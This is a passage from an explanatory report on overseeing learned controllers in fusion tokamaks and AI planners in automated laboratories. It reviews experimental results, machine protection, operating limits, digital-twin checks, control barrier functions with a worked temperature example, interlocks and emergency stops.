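where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The Lausanne team used γ = 0.99 and a controller that acted 10,000 times a second. A reward 100 steps ahead, or 10 milliseconds, therefore counted about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

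The work had five steps:

1. People set the goals, such as the plasma's current, position and outline. They turned each error into a score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores into the reward. Breaking a limit, such as the maximum coil current, ended the simulated run with a large penalty.
2. A simulator stood in for the tokamak. It calculated how coil voltages change the plasma's current and shape, but not how heat moves through the plasma. The team varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile between runs, because nobody would know their true values during a shot.
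3. The network practised on 5,000 copies of the simulator at once, usually for one to three days. A second, larger network estimated the future reward of each action to guide the training, but never ran on the tokamak.
4. The team froze the network, compiled it into a program that answers within 50 microseconds, and tested its timing.
5. On the tokamak, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over at a preset moment. The network then read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of all 19 coils. It did not learn anything more during the shot.

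In the basic test, the typical error was 0.5 per cent for the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres for its outline, against targets of 3 per cent and 2 centimetres. The method also produced controllers for harder shapes, including a tall plasma in which a vertical drift would almost triple in 0.7 milliseconds, or about seven control steps. In another test, the controller kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, which nobody had done on TCV before.

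These were real shots, and the networks needed no further tuning after training in simulation. There is less evidence that they beat conventional control, because the paper compares their results with the targets, not with the results of a conventional controller attempting the same shapes. According to the paper, existing methods could probably have held the two plasmas, though with much more preparation. The main gain is therefore in design effort, but the paper does not measure this in hours.

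Degrave and colleagues also say their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, sudden collapses of the plasma that can damage the machine. They recommend a separate layer of protection for tokamaks that cannot tolerate disruptions.

### Avoiding tearing instabilities at DIII-D

The magnetic field lines in a tokamak normally lie on nested surfaces. In a tearing instability, they break and reconnect into islands, which let energy escape and can grow until the plasma disrupts. Higher pressure produces more fusion but often makes tearing more likely.

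Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller to balance the two. From past DIII-D shots, they first built a model that predicts the pressure and the likelihood of tearing, T, 25 milliseconds ahead. This model then served as the simulator for reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

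β is a standard measure of plasma pressure, and k is the risk threshold the team chose. With k = 0.5, a plasma with a β of 2.3 scores 2.3 if T is 0.49, but −0.01 if T is 0.51. The controller could change the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the upper part of the plasma.

The paper describes six shots in detail.

| Shot | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, β target of 1.7 | Stable |
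| 193273 | Conventional, β target of 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| 193277 | AI, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |
| 193280 | AI, k = 0.5 | Reached the planned end of the steady phase |
| 193281 | AI, k = 0.7 | Reached the planned end, at a higher predicted risk |
| 193282 | AI, with added radio-frequency heating | Disrupted after the machine lost control of the plasma current, for reasons unrelated to the AI |

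Before the team used AI control, all but one of the session's shots disrupted, and afterwards only two did. This is encouraging but not a controlled comparison, because the team did not alternate the two kinds of control, and the earlier group includes shots in which tearing began before the AI controller had started. The stable conventional shot also shows that operators could avoid tearing by accepting a lower pressure. The best evidence for the AI is that shot 193280 reached its planned end and achieved more pressure over time than the stable conventional one.

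The paper's graphs of tearing risk are weaker evidence because the estimates come from the same kind of predictive model that was used to train the controller. The graphs show that the controller did what its training rewarded, but the true risk may have been different.

Shot 193277 is the most useful one for an overseer. The controller had a low threshold, so it kept cutting the beam power to reduce the risk. The model could predict the final instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller commanded another cut. But the power was already at a minimum that operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state, and the team had not included this minimum in the training. A limit added after training can leave a controller with no effective action. Before approving a learned controller, a reviewer could check each of the machine's limits against those in the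 simulator.

### Real-machine results since 2025

Newer experiments apply machine learning to other parts of the shot. Wang, Pau and colleagues used it to plan the rampdown, in which operators reduce the plasma current to end a shot (*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, 2025). Xing, Ma and colleagues used it to hold the plasma at the right height in the Chinese company ENN's EXL-50U tokamak (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026). Sonker, Hu and colleagues tried to control how rotation and temperature vary between the centre and edge of the plasma in the DIII-D tokamak (*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, 2026).

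| Experiment | Real shots | Comparison | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV rampdown, Wang and colleagues | 9, including 2 spent on a software fault | 5 earlier high-performance shots | Disruptions in early shots |
| EXL-50U height, Xing and colleagues | More than 10, with 7 analysed in the comparison | Conventional control earlier in the same shot | Poorer control once the plasma current began to fall |
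| DIII-D profiles, Sonker and colleagues | 2 | Target values only | Typical temperature error of 52 per cent of the average target |

Software had the smallest role during the shot in the TCV experiment. The team trained a model on 311 past shots, only five of which were in the high-performance range of interest. They then used reinforcement learning to produce a plan, which people entered into the control system by hand. Two shots without such a plan had disrupted at a current of about 80 kiloamperes. After several rounds of correction and retraining, five shots in a row ended at low current and low stored energy. The team also predicted and completed two rampdowns from a current 20 per cent higher, for which TCV had no data in this kind of plasma.

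The improvement in stored energy over the five earlier shots was statistically significant, but the improvement in current was significant only when the two debugging shots were excluded. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and the condition of a tokamak's walls drifts over time.

Better control of the plasma's height would be valuable at EXL-50U. In one series of 251 shots, 95 disrupted, and vertical displacement accounted for about three-quarters of the causes the team identified. In the comparison, both controllers usually kept the average error between 1 and 5 millimetres, and the learned one used less coil voltage in all seven shots. However, each test lasted only a tenth of a second, and the learned controller always took over a plasma that the conventional one had just been controlling. Reversing the order in half the shots would make the comparison fairer.

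Sonker and colleagues present their two DIII-D shots as demonstrations, not as statistical evidence of an improvement. The typical error in rotation was 20 per cent of the average target. We cannot tell whether that is good for such a difficult task without a conventional controller working towards the same targets for comparison.

Other groups are working on controlling the plasma's shape. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the Lausanne approach to a larger tokamak, and *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes a demonstration on MAST Upgrade in Britain. Learned control works on real plasmas, at least for short periods. None of these experiments shows that it is more reliable than conventional control over months of ordinary operation.

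### The gap between simulator and machine

A controller can do well in a simulator by relying on something that is not true of the real machine. This problem arose in the experiments above in several ways, and most of the teams found at least a partial remedy.

On TCV, a power supply sometimes got stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction. The team added a penalty for currents near zero, and the network learned to raise the voltage and cross that region quickly. The team also ended simulated runs that entered conditions where it knew the simulator was inaccurate.

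Sensor data can also differ between training and live operation. At DIII-D, the training data came from smooth reconstructions that software produces after a shot, but a live controller has to use faster, noisier estimates. Sonker and colleagues trained a second network to convert the smooth data into signals resembling the live ones. In a simulated test of rotation control with such signals, where a perfect score is zero, a controller trained without this step scored −1,032 and one trained with it scored −405. The team has not yet trained the controller to handle sensors or heating systems that fail completely, although it says such failures are common in real tests.

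Small control errors can have large effects. One TCV rampdown disrupted because the gap between the plasma and the inner wall was slightly wrong, which made the vertical instability grow much faster. The team then added random gap errors to the training, and later shots had similar errors without the same rise in instability.

The plasma also changes during a shot. The EXL-50U controller worked well while the plasma current was steady and got worse as the current fell during the rampdown, because its model no longer matched the machine. Approval based on the steady phase should not extend to the rampdown without further tests.

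These problems are a reason to be cautious about controllers that have run only in simulation. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) describes one such controller, trained for a plasma on the scale of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. It adjusts the current, heating and height-to-width ratio of the plasma to control its stored energy and a measure of magnetic stability. The researchers tested the controller with different physics models and with an error in the energy measurement, which is more than many simulation studies do.

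In the measurement test, a good controller brings the *measured* energy back to its target. If the sensor reads 20 megajoules too high, the true energy then ends up 20 megajoules below the target. The controller has worked correctly, but the plasma is not in the state the operators asked for. Only a second, independent measurement would reveal the error.

### TORAX and the SPARC machine

Choi and colleagues used TORAX, a plasma simulator that Google DeepMind released as open-source software in May 2024. It simulates how temperature, density and electric current change in the plasma's core. TORAX is also differentiable, meaning it can compute how a small change to each input would affect the result. A program searching for better settings can use this to calculate which way to adjust them instead of trying changes at random.

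In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the US company that is building the SPARC tokamak in Massachusetts. The aim of SPARC is to produce more fusion power than the power needed to heat the plasma. Physicists write this as Q > 1, where Q is fusion power divided by heating power. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three areas of work:

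- fast simulation with TORAX, so that the company can try out operating plans before SPARC runs
- a search through possible plans for those that produce the most energy within the machine's limits
- reinforcement learning for real-time control, starting with ways to spread the exhaust heat along the wall

The third area would give the software the most control, and it is the least settled. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* says only that AI could become part of SPARC's control system.

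The most concrete benefit so far is in setting up and running simulations, where a manager at the company says TORAX saved "countless hours". The claim is believable, but it is a customer's testimonial, not a measurement. Google has also invested in the company and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from its first power plant, so neither partner is a neutral judge.

SPARC was still under construction in summer 2026. Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said in August that it was "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company had announced the $1 billion round in July, bringing its total funding to $4 billion (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). Ten months earlier, Nuclear Engineering International had reported that full-power operation was planned for 2026 or 2027, but 2026 now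 looks very unlikely. Until SPARC produces a plasma, nobody can check the partnership's simulations against the machine itself.

### Laser fusion and stellarators

In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the fusion company CFS acknowledges that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy so far. That machine is the National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which fires 192 lasers at a small target. On 5 December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. The experiment was a scientific milestone, but the facility was not a working power source because it drew far more energy from the grid than the fuel released.

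Before the shot, Livermore researchers used machine learning to combine simulations with data from earlier experiments, and put the chance of ignition at more than 70 per cent. They described the forecast in *Science* in 2025. It deserves some credit because it came before the result. But one success is weak evidence that the probability was accurate, since ignition is only 1.4 times as likely under a 70 per cent forecast as under a 50 per cent guess. A better test would compare the forecasts for many shots with how often ignition followed. People designed the target and decided to fire, so the software had no control over the experiment.

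Livermore has since developed AI agents that turn a designer's request into simulations of fuel capsules and run large numbers of them on a supercomputer. This moves more of the design work to software, but researchers still have to build a promising capsule and fire the lasers at it to learn whether it works.

Stellarators are another alternative to the tokamak. They hold the plasma with twisted coils and do not need a large current in the plasma, which removes a major cause of disruptions. However, their shape is complicated, and designers need many numbers to describe it. Machine learning can replace some of the slow calculations and suggest new shapes, and in 2025 the German company Proxima Fusion released an open dataset of computed plasma shapes for this purpose. These results also come from simulation. It takes years to find out whether engineers can build the coils accurately enough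 and whether the plasma then behaves as predicted.

### Whether AI has brought a fusion power plant closer

None of these results shows that a fusion power plant will arrive sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its first plant, ARC, to supply the grid in the early 2030s. Nuclear Engineering International notes that many consider this too ambitious, and Trabish found that experts still disagreed in 2026 about how soon fusion could become commercial.

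The partners say that AI will accelerate fusion, but in their announcements they keep the early 2030s as the date for the first plant and do not say how much later the plant would come without AI. Mumgaard argues that AI will help the company meet its target, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

AI could still save time in some parts of the work. If better plans halved the number of shots SPARC needed to reach Q > 1, the company might save months of operation. It would still have to finish SPARC, build ARC, find materials that survive years of neutron bombardment, produce tritium fuel and obtain a licence. Faster synthesis in materials research has the same limit, because the other steps take as long as before. A convincing claim of time saved would include the number of shots or months a team needed to reach a milestone with the software, and a fair estimate of how many it would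 have needed without it.

### How a learned controller gets onto the machine

A bad shot can put a tokamak out of use for months, so fusion teams give a learned controller access in stages, and several people can refuse that access.

The first check is a review of the proposal. Researchers typically explain what they want to test, in what kind of plasma and with which equipment. Other scientists and the operations staff then judge whether the experiment deserves machine time and whether the machine can run it safely. Competition for time makes the review serious, and Sonker and colleagues describe access to DIII-D as "competitive and rare".

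Tests in simulation come next and should cover the software's timing as well as its decisions, since a correct command that arrives late can be as harmful as a wrong one. The DIII-D system also lets operators replace a predictor's output with an artificial signal, so they can check how the rest of the control system would respond to an alarm without waiting for a real instability.

On the day of an experiment, a session leader usually decides which shot to run next after consulting the machine's operators. Rothstein and colleagues explain that engineers are responsible for the equipment, while physics operators pass on the experimenters' requests and can refuse them. The control software has a similar structure. A learned controller at the top sends a general request, such as one for more heating power, to lower-level programs, which check whether it is within the configured limits and work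 out the detailed commands.

The DIII-D framework adds several checks. If an essential measurement is missing or out of date, the controller issues no command. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, the framework blocks both and informs the operators. It also keeps every command between a fixed minimum and maximum. Nine experiments had used the framework by late 2025, which suggests that the checks are practical.

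Teams can also limit how long a controller is in charge. In the EXL-50U shot that the paper shows in detail, the learned controller ran the machine for 200 milliseconds, and the standard system ran it before and after. This kept the experiment small, although the plasma can still be in a poor state when the standard system takes over again.

The last safeguard is machine protection, which should work whatever the controller does. It is a separate system with its own measurements and simple rules, such as a maximum coil current or wall temperature. When a rule is broken, it can switch off the heating, start an emergency rampdown or inject material that spreads the plasma's energy more evenly. It should not depend on the learned controller's sensors or software, because a single fault could then disable both. People cannot do this job because some vertical instabilities develop in less than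 a millisecond, which is too fast even for the DIII-D framework.

Ending a shot is not always safe, however. A furnace can usually be left to cool, but a plasma has to lose its current and energy in a controlled way, and this often brings it closer to an instability. Wang and colleagues cite a record-breaking campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, in which most disruptions happened while operators were ending the shot. Raising the current by about 15 per cent increased the share of disrupted shots from about 20 to about 50 per cent. Rothstein and colleagues note that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad command, and suggest a prepared shutdown sequence as a future default. Reviewers should therefore ask what the machine will do after the controller stops, and whether anyone has tested that response starting from the plasma state in question.

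### A few dozen shots a day

The slow pace of tokamak experiments makes all this possible. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) says that TCV can hold a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down and reset. Several groups therefore share at most 32 shots in an eight-hour day, while an automated materials laboratory can process a hundred or more samples in a day.

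The pause between shots lets people review each shot but not each decision within it, because the Lausanne controller sends 190,000 voltage commands a second, 10,000 to each of 19 coils. A materials laboratory could add a similar pause after each batch, and would lose less time than a tokamak does because it could prepare the next batch while people reviewed the last one.

The slow pace also makes reliability hard to prove. If a controller fails with probability p on each shot, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Five successes, as in the TCV rampdowns, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a team would need 299 successes in a row, which would take more than nine full days on TCV with no other users. A materials laboratory running 100 samples a day could do the same test in three days. Few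 fusion teams will get that much time for one controller, so they have to rely on machine protection that works even when the controller fails.

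## Setting physical limits before the machines run

A tokamak still has machine protection if its controller fails. An automated laboratory needs something similar, because its planner can write an instruction that is formally correct but dangerous. A command to add 50 millilitres of catalyst may name a real pump, a real vessel and a volume that fits, yet start a reaction that releases heat faster than the vessel can lose it. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories from researchers at several Chinese institutions, calls this mismatch the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". In a laboratory, a chemistry mistake that would be just a false sentence from a chatbot can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put someone in danger, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out.

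In *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, Tobias and Wahab (2025) name toxic emissions, fires and explosions as the main risks in chemistry and materials science. They add that automated laboratories usually handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most accidents. Biology is an exception because an escaped organism can multiply.

### Accidents and near misses

Accounts of accidents in automated laboratories are vague. *Safe-SDL* lists four kinds: reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robots that collided because their map was incomplete or something blocked a sensor, misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures, and departures from protocol that weakened biological containment. It gives no dates, places or references. There may be no public report of a dated accident at a named automated laboratory, but that would be weak evidence of safety,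 because laboratories have little reason to publicise accidents.

Factories have used robots for much longer, and even their accident records are sparse. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a search of US workplace accident records going back to 1984, which found 43 accidents involving robots, 29 of them fatal. These figures cannot give an accident rate. A study of 25 severe accidents between 1989 and 2006 is more useful because it describes how they happened. In most of them, the robot moved unexpectedly while a worker was inside its working area, and many happened while someone was troubleshooting a fault. A graduate student clearing a jammed rack is in the same position, so the procedure for clearing jams needs a safety review as much as the chemistry does.

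Near misses would provide earlier warnings if laboratories recorded them. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* examines an explosion in a conventional university laboratory. The day before, people had noticed static sparks several times, once as a cracking sound inside a pressure vessel when someone pressed a button on its gauge, but nobody investigated. A safety inspector had already visited 118 of the university's chemical laboratories, but the checklist did not cover gas storage tanks. An automated laboratory would have detected the sound only if someone had fitted a microphone.

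*LabRobFail* (2026) sorts robot failures in chemistry laboratories by severity, starting with collisions and spills, and a near-miss log could use the same scheme. Its "fatal" grade refers to damaged equipment, so an overseer should check how laboratories define their severity labels before comparing their records.

### How well language models recognise hazards

Laboratories would need fewer external limits if planners reliably noticed danger. *Safe-SDL* argues against relying on planners for this, partly on the basis of LabSafety Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions and open-ended scenarios about laboratory hazards. *Safe-SDL* reports that models often missed hazards in complex scenarios. It does not give scores, but two newer tests do.

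*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 164 tasks, using pictures from cameras on the head, torso and wrists of a robot standing at a workbench, a fume hood or a sink. For each task, the model had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and plan what to do, which could mean stopping or refusing. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory judgement more generally, with 756 questions based on real photographs, spectra and records. None of its five main categories is devoted to safety.

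| Test | Models' scores (%) | People's scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LABSHIELD, multiple choice | GPT-5.2: 76.4; Gemini 3 Pro: 77.1 | 92.0 |
| LABSHIELD, open-ended safety | GPT-5.2: 53.7; Gemini 3 Pro: 52.6 | 87.3 |
| LabOPBench, all questions | Claude Opus 4.7: 45.8; GPT-5.5: 43.6 | Not tested |
| LabOPBench, 100 synthesis questions | Claude Opus 4.7: 43.7; GPT-5.5: 43.5 | PhD participants: 45.9; undergraduates: 31.0 |

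The models did much better when they could choose from a list of answers. A supplier who quotes only a multiple-choice score therefore leaves out the harder task of noticing the hazard without hints. Stronger models have come out since both tests and would presumably score higher.

The comparison with PhD participants suggests that physical limits are also needed because human experts make mistakes. On those 100 questions, the participants earned less than half the marks, and the best models scored only about two points lower. A laboratory needs limits that hold whether a model or a chemist makes the wrong decision.

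### Reviewing the hazards of a whole campaign

No single safeguard stops every kind of error, so engineers put several in a row.

| Layer | When it acts | What applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard review | Before the campaign | People |
| Operating limits | Throughout the campaign | People write them; software enforces them |
| Simulation | Before each procedure | A software model of the laboratory |
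| Checks before execution | Before each command | Software |
| Real-time limits | While the equipment runs | The control system |
| Interlocks | When a reading or condition passes a fixed threshold | Circuits, valves and relief devices |
| Emergency stop | At any moment | A person or a detector |

A conventional safety committee reviews one written procedure, but a planner may write hundreds, so the committee has to review everything the planner could choose. For example, the 21 metal chlorides in Berkeley's lithium campaign can form 210 pairs, which a chemist could check against a table of incompatible substances, and 1,330 groups of three, which would need software or some grouping by type. For temperature, quantity and heating time, the reviewers can start with the most extreme combinations the planner is allowed to request.

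Removing a hazard is better than controlling it. *Safe-SDL* gives three examples from materials synthesis: limiting the total energy a process could release, using enough thermal mass that the materials survive a complete cooling failure, and working under an inert gas to prevent oxidation. These measures matter most when a process is too fast for a person or a language model to intervene. Flash Joule heating, for example, passes a burst of current through a sample and can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

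The reviewers also need to know what the robots cannot detect. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that the distance and force sensors on laboratory robots do not detect small hazards such as a stray vial, a contaminated glove or a spill. A robot may also fail to detect that it has dropped something. Each hazard that the existing sensors miss needs a new sensor, a physical barrier or a person to check for it.

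### Writing the operating limits

Operating limits turn the review into rules that a computer can check. *Safe-SDL* borrows the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and conditions in which a car may drive itself. It represents the laboratory by a state, x, a list of numbers that includes temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. Each limit is a function of the state, and the laboratory is within its limits when

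cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every limit i.

For example, a laboratory might set these three:

- T − 200 ≤ 0, so the reactor stays at or below 200 °C
- V − 80 ≤ 0, so a 100-millilitre vessel holds no more than 80 millilitres
- 2 − d ≤ 0, so the robot arm stays at least 2 centimetres from the glassware

All the limits have to hold at once. They can also cover combinations, such as two chemicals that must never share a vessel, and sequences, such as closing a door before heating.

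Limits on an experiment's physical state, such as its temperature, protect against more than limits on commands do. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, give the example of a heater that accepts only target temperatures between 4 and 150 °C. This would block a request for 1,500 °C caused by a misplaced zero. It would not stop a reaction that starts at 140 °C and then heats itself to 220 °C, because every command was within range. To guard against that, the laboratory has to measure the temperature and respond to it.

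A system can be within its limits now and still be unable to stay within them. A reactor at 199 °C that is warming by 10 °C a minute satisfies the first limit but may already be impossible to cool in time. *Safe-SDL* therefore defines a smaller set of states, the safety envelope, from which the system can always stay within its limits.

The planner should not be able to edit any of these limits. In *PUDA* (2026), a software layer between AI agents and laboratory equipment, an agent can choose a named command and fill in its parameters, but cannot rewrite the code that drives the device. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes similar restrictions on an agent that runs a chemistry robot. The robot accepts one campaign at a time, and only after a technician has completed the setup at the computer beside it. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the system waits for a person. It stores the fault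 count on disk, so restarting the server does not reset the count. Details like this are worth checking because people and agents often try restarting a stuck program first.

### Simulating and checking each procedure

*Safe-SDL* proposes handling each physical operation somewhat as a bank's database handles a payment, which either goes through completely or is cancelled. The sequence has six steps:

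1. Create: the planner requests a change, and the system logs the request with its reasons.
2. Read: the system reserves the equipment so that nothing else can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. Undergo: a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory, simulates the operation from start to finish.
4. Test: the system checks the simulated path against the operating limits, allowing for uncertainty in the model.
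5. Do: the equipment carries out the operation, and the system aborts if the readings depart too far from the simulation.
6. Confirm: the system checks that the result matches the request, then releases the equipment.

The third step covers the whole path because an operation can begin and end safely but be dangerous in between. In the framework's main example, a planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the proposal and returns a request for a slower addition. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes. The example shows how the sequence ought to work, but it is weak evidence because *Safe-SDL* calls it a documented intervention without giving a date, a laboratory or a measured temperature.

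Simulation is least reliable for the experiments that most need it. To predict a temperature spike, a simulation needs data on how much heat the reaction releases and how fast, and nobody may have measured either for a new mixture. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions in such cases. Container volumes, clearances and maximum stirring speeds are easier to model because people can measure them beforehand, and *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) builds them into its digital twin.

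Some checks do not need a simulation. *LabEvolver* (2026) tests whether each command is well formed, whether it makes sense at that point in the procedure, and whether it is physically possible. The second test stops a robot from reaching for the pH meter while still holding a test tube.

Laboratories already have safety rules, but these are in manuals written for people. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to convert such rules into checks that run during an experiment. In tests, the share of unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent. About three-fifths of the unsafe events remained, so a laboratory could not rely on these checks alone.

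The comparison with a database does not hold when something fails halfway, because a robot cannot unmix two liquids the way a bank can reverse a payment. Zhang and colleagues, whose group overlaps with the one behind *Safe-SDL*, acknowledge this and suggest labelling operations that cannot be undone, so that the system can require a higher level of approval or refuse to retry them automatically. They also distinguish "accepted", which means that a command has joined the device's queue, from "completed". Software that treats the two as the same could start heating a vessel before the solvent has arrived.

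Confirmation depends on what the instruments can distinguish. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that made both the intended product and an unexpected by-product of exactly the same mass. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish them, so the system carried on and produced a complicated mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which responds to how the atoms are connected. Nobody was in danger in this case, but someone could have been if the next step had been safe only for the intended product.

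### A real-time limit, worked through

Once a reaction is running, the control system can keep it within limits by using a control barrier function. This is a rule that permits less and less movement towards a limit as the limit gets closer. Suppose the limit is 200 °C. The remaining margin is

h = 200 − T

and the rule is that the margin may not shrink faster than a fixed fraction of itself, γ, per minute:

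dh/dt ≥ −γh.

If γ is 0.1, this means that

dT/dt ≤ 0.1 × (200 − T).

The reactor is at 190 °C, 10 °C below its limit, and the planner sends a command to heat it by 5 °C a minute. At that margin the rule allows only 1 °C a minute, so a filter between the planner and the heater reduces the rate to that. At 150 °C, the filter would have passed the same command unchanged. With several controls and several limits, the filter repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the planner's.

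If the planner keeps asking for 5 °C a minute, the temperature follows

T = 200 − 10e^(−0.1t)

where t is the time in minutes. It gets ever closer to 200 °C but never reaches it. This guarantee is a mathematical proof, which is why control barrier functions appeal to engineers. It depends on the filter's model of the reactor being correct.

Now suppose that the mixture starts to react and adds 3 °C a minute, which the model does not include. The filter still thinks that its commands alone determine the temperature. The true rate is

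dT/dt = 0.1 × (200 − T) + 3 = 0.1 × (230 − T)

so the temperature follows

T = 230 − 40e^(−0.1t).

| Minutes | Temperature if the model is right (°C) | Temperature with the hidden reaction (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190.0 | 190.0 |
| 1 | 191.0 | 193.8 |
| 3 | 192.6 | 200.4 |
| 10 | 196.3 | 215.3 |
| 30 | 199.5 | 228.0 |

The reactor crosses its limit after 2.9 minutes and eventually levels off at 230 °C. It levels off only because the filter commands cooling above 200 °C, and at 230 °C that cooling balances the heat from the reaction. If the equipment can switch off its heater but not cool the vessel, and little heat escapes, the temperature keeps climbing by 3 °C a minute. Many reactions also speed up as they get hotter, so the real outcome could be worse.

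A better filter would compare the predicted temperature rise with the measured one. In the first minute it would detect the reactor warming at nearly 4 °C a minute instead of the predicted 1, and would trigger cooling. This works only if the cooling is strong enough. By definition, a control barrier function requires that, at every point in the safe region, some available command satisfies the rule. The AI controller in the DIII-D tokamak shot that ended in a disruption lacked this kind of guarantee, because its heating power was already at the minimum.

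Engineers can also leave a margin for what they do not know. Here the overshoot is 3/0.1, or 30 °C, so a filter set to 170 °C would level off at 200 °C despite the hidden reaction, again assuming adequate cooling. Raising γ to 0.5 would reduce the overshoot to 6 °C, but the filter would then have allowed the planner's original request at 190 °C, and it would need stronger cooling for each degree over the limit. Whoever approves the limits should therefore see the value of γ, the largest unexpected heat source the margin allows for, and the test that showed how fast the reactor can cool.

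Zhang and colleagues propose a monitor that tracks several limits together. It divides each margin by a fixed scale and watches the smallest result. For example, a temperature 10 °C below its limit, on a scale of 50 °C, scores 0.2. A robot with 1 centimetre more clearance than its minimum, on a scale of 10 centimetres, scores 0.1, so the clearance is more urgent. The monitor would also intervene if a reading became too old, and would keep running during long waits, when the planner is idle but a reaction may still be going on. However, sensors take readings at intervals, and conditions can cross a limit between readings. The researchers say that laboratories have to measure these delays on their own equipment.

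### Interlocks and emergency stops

An interlock is a device that forces equipment into a safer state when a condition is met, regardless of what the planner commands. A hard-wired interlock does this through a circuit instead of a program. Like machine protection on a tokamak, it should have its own sensor. Pressure vessels also have rupture disks and relief valves, which open under pressure alone and so still work if all the computers fail.

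An interlock has to take the right action as well as act in time. Suppose a separate thermostat cuts the heater at 195 °C in the example above. With the hidden reaction, the reactor reaches that temperature after about 1.3 minutes. In a well-insulated vessel, the reaction alone then adds the last 5 °C in another 1.7 minutes, so the reactor crosses 200 °C less than ten seconds later than it would without the interlock. To protect this reactor, the interlock would have to cut the power and also either start the cooling or stop the reaction chemically. A reviewer who only confirms that an over-temperature cut-out exists would miss this problem.

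The timing also rules out relying on a person at night. A student messaged at 3 a.m. will probably need more than three minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem.

The emergency stop is for dangers that the other layers do not cover. Robots may carry on working through a fire unless someone shuts them down, according to an early version of *Chemist Eye* (2025), and mobile robots carry lithium batteries that can make a fire worse. The published version (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of colour, depth and infrared cameras that looks for fires, missing protective equipment and people who may have collapsed. This system could partly replace a person in the room, but it uses an AI model to interpret the images, so it should supplement rather than replace smoke detectors and stop buttons.

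Testing an emergency stop is straightforward. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests of service robots for places such as libraries and underpasses. The testers pressed the stop button and checked that the robot stopped at once. They also drove one robot into a measuring device at 0.3 metres a second to measure how hard it would hit a person. That robot usually detected obstacles with its camera, but the camera was not safety-rated, which means nobody had certified it for protecting people. The safety case therefore had to rely on other devices, including the bumper. The same distinction applies to a laboratory robot that uses an ordinary camera to avoid people.

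Stopping a robot in a chemistry laboratory may not make the situation safe. An arm may freeze while holding an open vial over a hot plate, and a stopped stirrer can let heat build up in one part of a vessel. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for tested stop functions and a formal safety case for unattended work. The safety case should specify what each device does after a stop.

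Restarting can also be risky. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, an operator used a remotely controlled arm to clean up a simulated spill and tidy glassware, which could spare someone from entering a contaminated room. But the function that returned the arm to its neutral position did not check for collisions, so it relied on clear space and an attentive operator.

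### What laboratories have tested so far

Many of these layers are old and well understood. Chemical plants have used relief valves and interlocks for decades, and the mathematics of control barrier functions is sound. There is much less evidence for the newer layer, software that checks an AI planner's commands in a working laboratory. *Safe-SDL* leaves empirical results from deployment to future versions. Eight months later, Zhang and colleagues reported that they had built the control software, the connections to devices and a basic log. Their safety gate was still a proposal, and they had not yet run hardware tests or gathered safety statistics.

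They specify which statistics would be convincing: how often the laboratory breaks a limit, what share of dangerous commands the gate stops, how often it blocks harmless ones, and how long the laboratory takes to reach a safe state after a fault. To obtain these figures, the team would have to cause faults deliberately, such as a slipped grip, a lost connection or an overheated vessel, while leaving the physical interlocks switched on. A laboratory could test this cheaply with water in the reactor and a temporary limit of 60 °C.

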